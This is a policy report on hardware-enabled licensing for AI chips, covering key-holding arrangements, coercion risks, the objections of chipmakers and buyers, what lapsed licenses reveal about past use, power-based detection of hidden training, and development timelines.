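The signers can each attach a signature for the chip to check, or they can use a cryptographic method to combine their contributions into one signature. A combined signature needs only one public key on the chip, and the signers can admit a new member or change how many must agree without altering any chips. That would be useful if a government left the scheme. But an owner can't tell from the chip whether a license still needs three of five signers or the group has quietly changed the rule. A cautious buyer might therefore prefer separate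 signatures, with the rule built into the chip.

### Who might hold the keys

The obvious candidates to decide on renewals are the exporting country's regulator and the chipmaker. Petrie thinks the chipmaker probably shouldn't decide, because refusing a customer would be bad publicity and the company might approve licenses too readily. A buyer might worry instead that the company would withhold renewals to win a commercial dispute.

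Petrie proposes that the regulator sign the licenses and the chipmaker deliver them from its existing servers. The chipmaker could not approve a license by itself, but it could still stop a customer's chips by failing to deliver one. Because a license is an ordinary file, the regulator could easily fix this by offering a second way to get it.

Allied governments could share the decision to renew a license. CNAS recommends that the United States coordinate its policy on chip mechanisms with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which hold important positions in the supply chain. If each of those four held a key alongside the US regulator, and a license needed signatures from three of the five, Washington alone couldn't stop a buyer's chips. That protection would be weak if the other governments usually followed Washington's lead, because three of them would have to sign over its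 objection.

Members of a treaty might choose a much lower threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a set of major states could be enough, so that disabling a device would require all of them to refuse. But any member could then keep its own chips running during an emergency stop.

If the buyer's own government could approve renewals with its signature alone, no foreign government could stop the buyer's chips, but the exporting country would also have no control over them. If renewals required signatures from both governments, the buyer would gain no protection and would depend on two governments instead of one.

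A domestic signer can also be a threat. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that need a device-specific license from the government of the country where they operate. They think this could help control the spread and misuse of AI, but warn that it would give the government more power over individual users. For example, a newspaper that ran its own models might have more to fear from its own government than from a foreign one.

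### Why refusing renewal is a stronger threat than an export ban

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves the old ones running. Suppose a country's AI chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year. It would lose about 0.5% of its chips in the first ten days of a ban and 20% after a year. If the chips instead ran on weekly licenses with a three-day reserve, and the signer refused all renewals, every chip would stop within ten days. The country would have little time to find another supplier or negotiate.

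The threat of refusing a renewal could work without anyone carrying it out. A government that expects to lose the use of its AI chips within ten days may give way in a trade dispute before the signer refuses any license. A regulator's record of refusals would therefore be poor evidence of whether it was using its position to coerce buyers.

Some proposals include this kind of leverage on purpose. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing operating licenses. They don't expect the blocs to use the veto regularly, but it would give states that had fallen behind in AI some power to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. Whether this is coercion or a fair say in a dangerous technology depends on how dangerous AI is and whether each bloc has the same power over the others. If one exporting country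 runs the license scheme, its customers have no such power over it.

### The objections of chipmakers and buyers

NVIDIA, the leading AI chipmaker, opposes any control that could disable its chips remotely. In August 2025 it responded to proposals for such hardware with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure, attract hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compares the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also rejects the analogy with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

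The single-point-of-failure objection applies well to a system with one signer and one key, and it also applies to Petrie's thousands of security blocks if they all trust the same key. Shared signing, separate keys for each batch and divided backups weaken the objection but don't remove it.

NVIDIA's description fits chip licenses less well in other respects. NVIDIA objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a buyer could know about a license requirement and accept it in the sales contract. NVIDIA also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the equipment that uses its chips. CNAS would apply these mechanisms mainly to specialised data-center chips, so a scanner with its own processor would probably keep working. A hospital that sent its scans to a data center for analysis could still lose that service.

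NVIDIA cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Its key-escrow system let the government read messages the chip encrypted, and researchers found serious flaws in the design. The comparison is imperfect because a chip license gives the signer no access to the owner's data, but Clipper shows that built-in government access can make users distrust a device. Supporters of licensing accept this point, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) names Clipper as the kind of mechanism to avoid.

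#### China and the H20

NVIDIA published its statement days after the Chinese government raised the same concern. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had developed for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

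NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor, but an account that comments on behalf of China's state broadcaster still claimed that a hardware backdoor could shut them down, The Express Tribune reported in *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

"Mature" was a stronger description than the published proposals gave. In January 2024 CNAS wrote that chips from leading firms, including NVIDIA, already had many of the necessary features, but that the features still needed hardening. Petrie estimated that a reasonably robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. A suspicious buyer could read those reports as evidence that a shutdown mechanism was possible, but they don't show that the H20 contained one.

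By 12 August 2025, Beijing had also spent several weeks sending Chinese companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The case suggests that fear of a kill switch can hurt sales even when the manufacturer denies that one exists. The size of the effect is unclear because China had other reasons to reduce its dependence on American chips. Washington had banned H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, so Chinese buyers had just learned that they could lose their supply without any shutdown mechanism.

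#### Europe and the United Kingdom

Friendly buyers have expressed similar fears, though their 2026 statements are mostly about AI and cloud services. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," said Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*.

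Fortune (2026) traces the concern to US sanctions against the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after which Microsoft cancelled the prosecutor's email account. European leaders were worried about relying on Asia for microchips. A license requirement would add a second dependence, because a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Germany would also need license renewals from whoever signs them.

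In September 2026 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe risked being cut off from AI and argued that it must produce the technology itself, partly to preserve its autonomy (Reuters, *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns*, 2026). The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%, a gap that Lagarde called a bargaining chip against Europe (Stan, *Lagarde*, 2026).

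George Williamson, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, said in October that the UK should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, connects this warning to Washington's decision in June to temporarily block foreign access to Anthropic's top models. Williamson's remedy includes smaller, nationally owned models. If those models ran on chips with licenses controlled from abroad, the UK would still need foreign permission to use them, even though it owned both the models and the chips.

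Local data centers wouldn't solve the problem either. A Stanford report found that "sovereign AI" products from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI give countries more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology (Chang 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*). Chip licenses would increase dependence on US vendors unless the buyer's country had a say in signing them.

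### The case for licensing instead of a ban

Supporters of licensing compare it with existing export controls. US officials have no reliable way to find out who holds an AI chip after export. CNAS argues that they therefore restrict whole countries, which affects many harmless users. It expects these restrictions to keep growing as AI improves, because dangerous work will need fewer chips. Countries where smugglers operate may be next to face stricter rules. Licensing, combined with a way to verify chips' locations, could let those countries keep buying them.

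This is a strong argument for a buyer who would otherwise get no chips. A company in a country with a high risk of smuggling may reasonably prefer chips that could stop working in ten days to none. The argument is weak for a British hospital or a German carmaker that can already buy the same chips without such a condition, because licensing would add a risk and provide little in return. The scheme is therefore easier to defend when the buyer chooses it in exchange for access than when a government requires it on every chip.

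That distinction could disappear over time. CNAS notes that governments need not use the security features as soon as they are in the most powerful chips. This gives policymakers flexibility, but a buyer could accept a chip on generous terms and face stricter ones later. The same report proposes that the US Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to export markets if they build the required features. Buyers would want a promise too, covering the grounds for refusing a renewal for as long as the chip lasts, because governments can change policy quickly, as the three-month ban on the H20 showed.

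CNAS also denies that offline licensing implies an "at-will remote shutdown capability", and says that several governments and companies might have to agree on each license. Whether the denial holds depends on the design. With one signer, no published grounds for refusal and daily licenses, the signer could stop any chip within a few days for any reason, with nearly the same effect on the owner as a remote shutdown. Requiring several parties to agree unanimously would make this worse, because any one of them could block a renewal. To prevent shutdown at will, a scheme has to set the threshold for approval low enough that blocking a renewal takes refusals from several parties.

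Each side predicts that the other's policy would drive customers away from American chips. CNAS says this about broad export controls, which encourage foreign companies to remove US suppliers, and NVIDIA says it about kill switches. Both could be right, since the two policies could drive away different customers.

### Fixed rules and discretionary refusals

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a ruleset, which chips apply automatically to everyone, and discretionary enforcement, in which an authority can restrict a particular user's chips. Under a ruleset, a chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks, whoever owned the chip. Ordinary operating licenses are a form of discretionary enforcement.

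Rules of this kind make it harder to single out an enemy, but chips can apply only rules that depend on the computation itself. Aarne and Petrie point out that searching a computer system for weaknesses is useful to both attackers and defenders. A chip can't distinguish between the two, so some decisions would still need human judgment.

Fixed rules also don't remove the power to refuse a renewal if the firmware containing them expires. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, chips need regular firmware updates, and major states or blocs must all sign each one. If they couldn't agree on an update, every chip would lock, so a single state could demand concessions for its signature. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because they would keep running when everyone else's stopped.

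Aarne and Petrie propose making it easier to continue existing rules than to change them. New rules would need every state's signature, but a majority, or even a single state, could extend the existing ones. The risk is that a state might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the signing keys could number everything they sign and refuse to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

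Aarne and Petrie also propose a fallback for when the current rules expire, which they compare to a bill of rights because no signer could take away the uses it allows. Chips in sufficiently small clusters could always run any computation, and any chip could permanently run models that authorities had once approved as safe. This would protect many hospitals and small businesses from coercion, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

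Aarne and Petrie use "sovereignty guarantees" to mean assurances that one state's AI development won't threaten another's security, especially its nuclear deterrent. This differs from the independence that European buyers want, because a country could receive such an assurance and still depend on a foreign signer for every chip in its data centers.

Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative that avoids refusals. States could use the chips only to verify what each side is doing, and respond to violations with sanctions or by leaving the agreement. Owners could decline to provide a report, and their chips would keep working. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than binding rules for an agreement between major powers. But it would not prevent the use of a stolen chip, because the new owner is not party to any agreement.

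### Testing the safeguards

#### Licenses issued in advance

A buyer who already holds three months of licenses has three months to negotiate, appeal or find other chips. But the same licenses would let a dangerous project continue for three months after an emergency stop. In 90 days at 20% of peak performance, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do more than 15 times the amount of computation set by the EU threshold, while a hospital network with 100 H100s would do less than 2% of that amount. The signer could therefore give small owners long advance licenses and large clusters short ones.

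This would work only if the signer knew who controlled the chips. Seven supposedly separate owners with 1,000 H100s each could together pass the threshold in 90 days.

Advance licenses also work only in the firmware design, since random nonces rule them out for security blocks. Owners of chips with security blocks would therefore depend more on the signer's goodwill.

A third party could hold the advance licenses and release them only if the signer refused renewal for an improper reason. But someone would have to judge which reasons were improper. The third party would in effect become another signer, and the exporter would have to trust it not to release licenses during a real emergency.

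#### Published rules and a right to appeal

A signer could publish its grounds for refusing a renewal. CNAS gives two that would be easy to state: the owner acquired the chip in violation of export controls, or the owner refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. A published list would make it harder to justify refusing a license over an unrelated trade dispute, and courts or other governments could hold the signer to the list.

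But the chip would stop even if the refusal was unlawful. Petrie's designs don't check the signer's reasons, so the owner would have to challenge the refusal in court. In the weekly example, the owner learns of the refusal with three days of use left, and few courts could hear both sides and decide in that time.

The owner would therefore need a temporary license until the appeal ended. If the signer also controlled temporary licenses, it could refuse those too. An appeals body with its own key would be safer, provided each of its licenses lasted only a few weeks and covered only the disputed chips. Chips that an inspector had found missing shouldn't qualify, because a temporary license would give a thief more computing time.

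An emergency stop is harder to reconcile with appeals because it is meant to take effect before everyone has had a hearing. The rules could let the signer refuse all renewals for a short period and require other parties to approve any extension. If the stop had to apply to every owner, using it as a bargaining tool would also harm owners in the signer's own country.

#### Keys divided between rivals

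If the United States and China each held a key and renewals required both signatures, either country could stop every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign. With only one signature required, an emergency stop would work only if both countries agreed to refuse.

Adding a third signer and requiring two of the three signatures would prevent either rival from acting alone, but any two members could then combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for extending firmware rules among three blocs. They also note that some people might welcome such a combination, because it could force a powerful state to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety measures. A state that expected to be in the minority would probably demand a veto before joining.

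The rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a security processor built to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then license chips secretly through a backdoor in its own processor. But either could stop the device by deliberately changing its processor's output, so this arrangement also makes a rogue approval harder and a refusal easier.

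The best threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the scheme. To deter theft, requiring two signatures out of five seems sensible, because a thief would need two keys and four signers would have to refuse before an honest owner lost service. Most governments have little reason to license another country's stolen chips, so a low threshold adds little risk. A treaty that limits the largest training runs needs a higher threshold, even though this increases the risk of coercion, because the members themselves may want to break the limit.

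Smaller countries would probably not get their own keys in such a treaty, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could share one as a bloc. If every signature were required, the bloc could block other countries' licenses but couldn't keep its own members' chips running when a larger state refused to sign. To do that, it would need the power to extend its members' licenses without that state's signature, which is the power an exporting country would be least willing to give.

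## What a lapsed license proves about past use

When a chip's license lapses, a regulator may want to know what the chip did while it was running. An inspector investigating an illegal training run, for example, might ask whether a particular group of chips could have carried it out. Licensing leaves four kinds of evidence: the licenses the signer issued, the licenses the chip accepted, any signed readings from its meter, and the date renewal requests stopped.

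### What each record shows

If the signer has issued a chip licenses for 3 × 10^15 clock cycles, the chip can't have done more authorized work than that. This assumes that the meter counted every cycle, that the chip halted when its allowance reached zero, and that it never accepted a license twice. It also assumes that the signer's list of licenses is complete, which it won't be if a thief has copied the key. If any of these assumptions fails, the chip may have done more work, and the signer's records won't show it.

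The same licenses don't prove any minimum amount of use. The owner may never have loaded them, the chip may have sat idle while its clock ran, or it may have lost its allowance when someone switched it off.

A signer may want to prove that it did *not* issue a license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the case of a state that wants to convince other states that a chip they can't inspect isn't running. This is harder than proving that a license exists, which only requires showing the license. A published list of licenses wouldn't be enough, because the signer could leave one out. Numbering every signature, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for firmware rules, would leave a gap in the sequence if the signer omitted one, but the other states would have to trust the devices that did the numbering.

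Knowing which license a chip accepted last can lower the ceiling on its past use. In the firmware design, the chip stores that license's ID and could include it in an attestation report. Suppose the signer has issued licenses 1 to 40 and the chip reports number 31. The chip can't have used more than 31 licenses, and its owner may hold nine more, enough for another 59 days. It may have used fewer than 31 if the owner skipped some. Accepting license 31 also doesn't show that the chip used up license 30, because a restart ends a license too. An owner who restarted an idle chip daily would go through a week-long license each day without computing anything.

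Petrie's main type of security block keeps no record of past use. Without attestation, even the signer's total is an unreliable measure of use, because an owner could submit made-up numbers as nonces and receive licenses that no chip can use.

A signed meter reading is better evidence than a lapsed license because it reports what the chip counted. If the chip keeps a running total that survives restarts, as Intel's meter certificate did for time, the difference between two readings shows how much the chip counted in between. Counting the cycles in which the matrix units were busy would establish a minimum amount of work, which a count of all clock cycles can't do. Each reading should include a nonce from the inspector so that the owner can't resend an old one.

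The reading is only as reliable as the meter and the signing key, and current chips lack a reliable meter. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can forge or reset its counters. The chip could then use a genuine key to sign a false total.

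None of these records identifies the program, the customer or the data. A hospital analysing scans and a laboratory training a forbidden model could use the same number of licenses and report the same totals. Petrie suggests that license applications could include the chip's location and purpose, but the regulator would still have to check whether this information was true.

### When 200 chips go silent

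A missing renewal request is the weakest evidence of the four, because very different events produce the same silence.

| Why a chip has stopped renewing | Most work it could have done since its last renewal | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| It is switched off | The last license, if it ran before the switch-off | The chip at its registered site, without power |
| It is broken | The last license, if it ran before the failure | The failed chip |
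| It is stolen but unaltered | The last license and any saved ones the thief also took | An empty slot at the registered site |
| It is running on saved licenses | The last license and the saved ones | A signed report of the last license ID |
| Someone has altered it to run without a license | As much as the hardware can do in the time | Signs of tampering |

Suppose 200 H100s stop renewing, each on a last license of 10^15 cycles. Each license allows at most 5.7 × 10^20 operations, so the chips may have done anywhere from zero to 1.1 × 10^23 operations in total on those licenses. If the owner had also saved ten licenses for each chip, these would allow up to 1.1 × 10^24 more. The maximum would then be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the chips would need at least 72 days to perform that many.

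If someone has altered the chips so that their licenses no longer limit them, their speed still limits how much they can compute. At their peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 200 H100s can do about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day, or 2.4 × 10^23 in two weeks and 6.3 × 10^24 in a year. An inspector who recovered the silent chips after two weeks could therefore rule out most of the 1.3 × 10^24 operations, even if the meters and every other safeguard had failed.

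Most silent chips will probably have innocent explanations. If an owner has 100,000 chips and 5% of them fail each year, about 96 will go silent in an ordinary week. Two hundred chips disappearing from one building in a week would stand out, but a thief who took ten a week might escape notice for a long time. The signer would need to know each owner's normal failure rate and ask to see the failed chips.

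Chips that have left their registered site are hard to find again. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no publicly known owner. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, which is about the power used by 10,000 H100s. A group of 200 H100s would use about a fiftieth of that.

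*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes accounting for every chip from checking that known chips do only what their owners have declared. A chip that stops contacting the license signer could pose either problem, and the signer can't tell which until someone visits the site.

### Narrowing the range

The signer can lower the maximum before any chip stops communicating by using Petrie's defense against stockpiling, which grants a chip new licenses only with proof that it has used the old ones. If this left each chip with at most one saved license, the most that the 200 chips could do would fall from 1.3 × 10^24 operations to 2.3 × 10^23, but the minimum would still be zero.

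Signed meter readings can raise the minimum estimate of past use above zero. Suppose each of the 200 chips sent a reading halfway through its last license, showing that its matrix units had been busy in 20% of cycles since the license began. The chips would have done about 1.1 × 10^22 operations before the reading and could do at most 5.7 × 10^22 afterward. Their total for the last license would therefore be between 1.1 × 10^22 and 6.8 × 10^22 operations, instead of between zero and 1.1 × 10^23.

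More frequent readings would narrow it further. The regulator would also learn more about the owner's business, such as when a company was training a new model.

If an inspector finds the chips, a fresh reading from each could show how many cycles it ran. This works only if a lapsed chip can still sign reports, so the designer should keep signing separate from the computing that the license controls. The inspector would also have to check each chip for tampering, because an altered meter could produce a false but plausible total. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections to look for tampering and to confirm that the chips are where they should be.

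A chip that no longer starts can't sign anything. In the firmware design, a laboratory might still be able to count the fuses the chip had burned, one for each license it had accepted, but owners would have to keep failed chips instead of scrapping them. The main type of security block would leave no such trace.

### Checking that a chip was idle

An owner might say that a silent chip was switched off or idle. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than that it is idle. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, owners would have to power chips off whenever other methods couldn't give enough assurance that the chips weren't doing prohibited work. Inspectors, or another approved method, would continually verify that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the same fallback and note that an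 operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

A chip can't compute without power, but an idle chip still draws some, which leaves room for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing an owner could be hiding from a power meter. In its measurements, an A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew between 63 and 96 watts with no work running, depending on what it had done just before. With measurement error included, the uncertainty was 41 watts, which could be ordinary overhead or hidden work.

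An owner could do some useful work on a supposedly idle chip, but it would be slow. The paper describes an idle machine as offering "almost no cover", but by its formula, 41 watts would be enough to run hidden work at about 5% of the chip's normal 16-bit capacity. That assumes the energy per operation the team measured for part of a real language model. The figure rises to about 26% for the lowest-energy operations the team measured, but those multiplied 8-bit zeros, which produces nothing useful.

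Far more work could go undetected on a partly busy chip. In the worst case, with declared work taking up 42% of the chip's capacity, the meter couldn't rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work in practice, they reached 41%. Their calculated worst case falls to 5.9% only under several further conditions, including that the verifier can observe the chip's clock, which nobody can yet do reliably from outside.

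The pattern of a chip's current over time reveals more about its use than the total energy does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to examples of permitted work, including idling, but none of training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways. In a separate test, it flagged only 0.1% of idle windows.

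As a continuous monitor, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency were typical, 200 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms over the 158 hours of the sample license. Inspectors would need a quick way to sort through them.

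The recordings of permitted work are a weak point, because the verifier has to make them on the owner's chips. If the recordings leave out a type of permitted work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the owner runs training during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training runs, but finds that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

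An electrical current sensor could also test whether the licensing mechanism works. A halted chip should look idle, so a training pattern after the license lapsed would show that the chip was still running. Someone would have to install the sensor beforehand, because it can't reconstruct earlier activity. It would also stay behind if a thief took the chip.

A regulator without a sensor could send the chip timed puzzles. Monfared and colleagues tested several kinds and found that response times can show whether the GPU is busy with other work. They treat the results as indicators of use rather than proof. The method doesn't work on a chip that has stopped computing because its license lapsed, since the chip can't solve the puzzles.

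### Finding out what a chip computed

Physical measurements can identify the general type of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an H200's power draw to distinguish between training AI models, running finished models, and non-AI work. Its classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen before. Such measurements could help an inspector decide whether a chip was training a model, but not which model or for whom.

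*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a similar test for a whole data center. The test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the test still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

In small-scale training, the same disguise required 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model. Disguised training would therefore use up roughly two to four times as much of a license allowance, so a given set of licenses would allow a much smaller hidden training run than their ceiling suggests.

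#### Licenses for approved work

The signer could instead limit what a license can be used for. Petrie suggests, as future work, licenses that permit computation only with specific model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or for approved workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a similar option, where an authority approves a single training run. If the chip enforced the restriction, a spent license would be evidence of what kind of work the chip did as well as how much.

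The chip might compute a hash of a finished model's weights and compare it with one in the license. This is harder for training, because the weights change at every step. The license would have to specify the starting weights, the program and the data, and the chip would have to check all three. Even a license for one finished model wouldn't show who used it or what they asked it to do. Owners would also need new licenses whenever they changed models, which would be a much greater burden than renewing a general license.

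#### Certificates of past work

Another approach lets the chip do any work but requires a record of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would check a sample of chips and verify that the training described in the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Proving which runs took place would help the owner show that the chips weren't used for a forbidden one.

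This fails if the owner can hide some of the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for a chip's certificates of the work it has done. The chip could store the certificates securely, or at least count them, so the verifier would notice if one was missing. A chip that stayed powered on continuously could keep them in ordinary memory. The verifier could also compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the total the owner's chips had available.

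Their remaining option uses offline licensing. The chip would lose some functions unless the verifier confirmed in time that it had received the latest certificates. The signer would then learn much more from a lapse. For the 200 silent chips, it would already have certificates for the work done before the last renewal, so only the later work would be unexplained. Saved licenses would weaken this advantage, because the chips could use them to keep working for weeks without handing over any certificates.

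Comparing chip-hours works better for large gaps than for small ones. The last licenses of the 200 chips cover 31,600 chip-hours. If the chips came from a data center of 10,000 chips, that would be 0.44% of the 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so an estimate accurate to 1% could miss it.

The accounts also have to show when a chip was really idle, or its owner could label hidden work as idle time. The guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would verify when its chip was idle or offline. It would also issue signed "receipts" for work, which other processors could combine. A regulator could then learn that a model's training had stayed below a limit without seeing the data or the exact amount of computing.

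#### A log inside the chip

Petrie also suggests that security blocks could together produce a tamper-resistant activity log, with each block attesting to the computations it had allowed. An attacker would then have to falsify many records and make them agree with each other. Petrie leaves the design to future work, which would have to overcome several difficulties.

Each block could record only its own additions or routing steps, so someone would have to reconstruct the program from thousands of fragments. The blocks would also need non-volatile memory, or the owner would have to export their records before every shutdown. Each block would need a secret key to sign its entries, but the main type of block was designed to hold no secrets, so adding the log would give attackers something to extract. A single logger for the whole chip would need only one key and could record more of the program,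 but it would be a single point of failure, like the guarantee processor.

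## How close chip licensing is to being built or required

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could have a firmware license running on existing chips within twelve months in the best case, with a proof of concept taking about three months and a more robust version six. But in April 2026, Ansari still listed built-in off-switches among the mechanisms with no working prototype. The most advanced chip security bill in Congress would require exporters to check where their chips are, but it would not make chips stop working without a license.

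### The firmware route and the hardware route

The firmware route is quicker because it relies on security features that chips such as the H100 already have. The manufacturer could load the new firmware onto unsold chips in the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie prefers a law that requires owners to install it. Without such a law, owners who refused could lose their warranty, or the "presumption of approval" that BIS gives some buyers when they apply for more chips.

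Those incentives should work on a cloud company that plans to keep buying chips, but they would have little effect on a smuggler, who doesn't apply to BIS and can't easily make a warranty claim. The update would therefore reach most chips in known data centers but few that have already been smuggled.

Petrie calls the development times rough, because chipmakers don't publish the details of their designs. Petrie also wants outside auditors and researchers to review the firmware and try to break it, since a chipmaker has reasons to keep the work cheap and avoid disrupting its customers. That review could add to the six months.

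New hardware takes longer. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Petrie says new chips are two to four years away but cites CNAS for the figure, so it is not independent support.

CNAS estimated how long the work would take once a company began it, so the lack of a finished chip in December 2026 doesn't show that the estimate was too optimistic. Counted from January 2024, the CNAS range runs from July 2025 to January 2028. If leading firms started in January 2027, the same range would run from mid-2028 to the start of 2031.

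Ansari also reports a CNAS estimate that the new chips would take four years to become sufficiently widespread, which would extend the range to between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The wait depends on how fast the new chips outnumber the old ones. If chips last five years and the world's stock stays the same size, four years of sales replace 80% of it, leaving 20% without the new hardware. If the stock doubles every year, at most about 6% lacks the new hardware after four years.

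A small remainder of older chips could still matter. One percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted is about 202,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. A treaty that limited the largest training runs would need another way to control these chips, such as inspections or firmware licenses.

Ansari argues that time is also limited. Governments can require such hardware fairly easily while only a few companies make advanced chips, but that concentration may not last, and developing the hardware and getting it into wide use could take about as long as the concentration lasts.

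Petrie recommends starting with firmware partly because a later hardware version could use licenses with the same structure, so the regulator could keep its approval process. That works if the new hardware still takes one license per chip, but Petrie's later security blocks each need a license for a fresh nonce. A signer that switched to these blocks could keep its rules and staff but would have to rebuild its servers and file formats.

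### What existed in 2026

Ansari's scale has four levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products, while "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
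| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Licensing based on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licensing that resists a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling by withholding renewals | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
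| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Licensing has several ratings because its difficulty depends mostly on who is trying to defeat it. The H100 already has signed firmware, attestation and keys fused into it at manufacture. A developer would have to add the license check, a protected meter and a reliable way to halt the chip. CNAS thought moderate effort would probably close these gaps and that physical security would be the main difficulty. This fits Ansari's ratings.

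The political rating for remote disabling reflects objections from states that don't want another country to control their chips. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the authority.

Ansari relied on public documents, so a chipmaker could have an unpublished prototype. Outsiders would find it hard to build one on a current AI chip, because secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. They could test a license check on a programmable chip or in a simulation, but neither would show how well an H100 withstands tampering by its owner.

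Regulation hasn't created much demand for a prototype. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three had relied on developers' own figures for their computing use. None had set up an independent technical way to check them.

### How much protection each setting demands

CNAS considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It proposes introducing protection in stages, which match these settings fairly closely.

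Signed firmware with rollback protection may be secure enough in a minimally adversarial setting, where the chip's owner spends little on getting around it and fears discovery, as long as no software flaw that is cheap to exploit works on every chip. CNAS suggests firmware licenses for exports that are already planned. If those licenses failed, the exporting country would be no worse off than without them.

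A covertly adversarial owner spends heavily but needs to stay hidden, like a state that wants to break a treaty while appearing to comply. In CNAS's next stage, tamper evidence, any attempt to open or alter the chip leaves a permanent mark. This doesn't stop the attack, so inspectors have to visit and check for the mark.

Inspections work well against large-scale cheating. If an owner has altered 5,000 of 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided tampering always leaves visible marks and the owner can't swap chips before the visit. An owner who has altered only 50 chips would probably escape detection, but 50 chips can't contribute much to a large training run.

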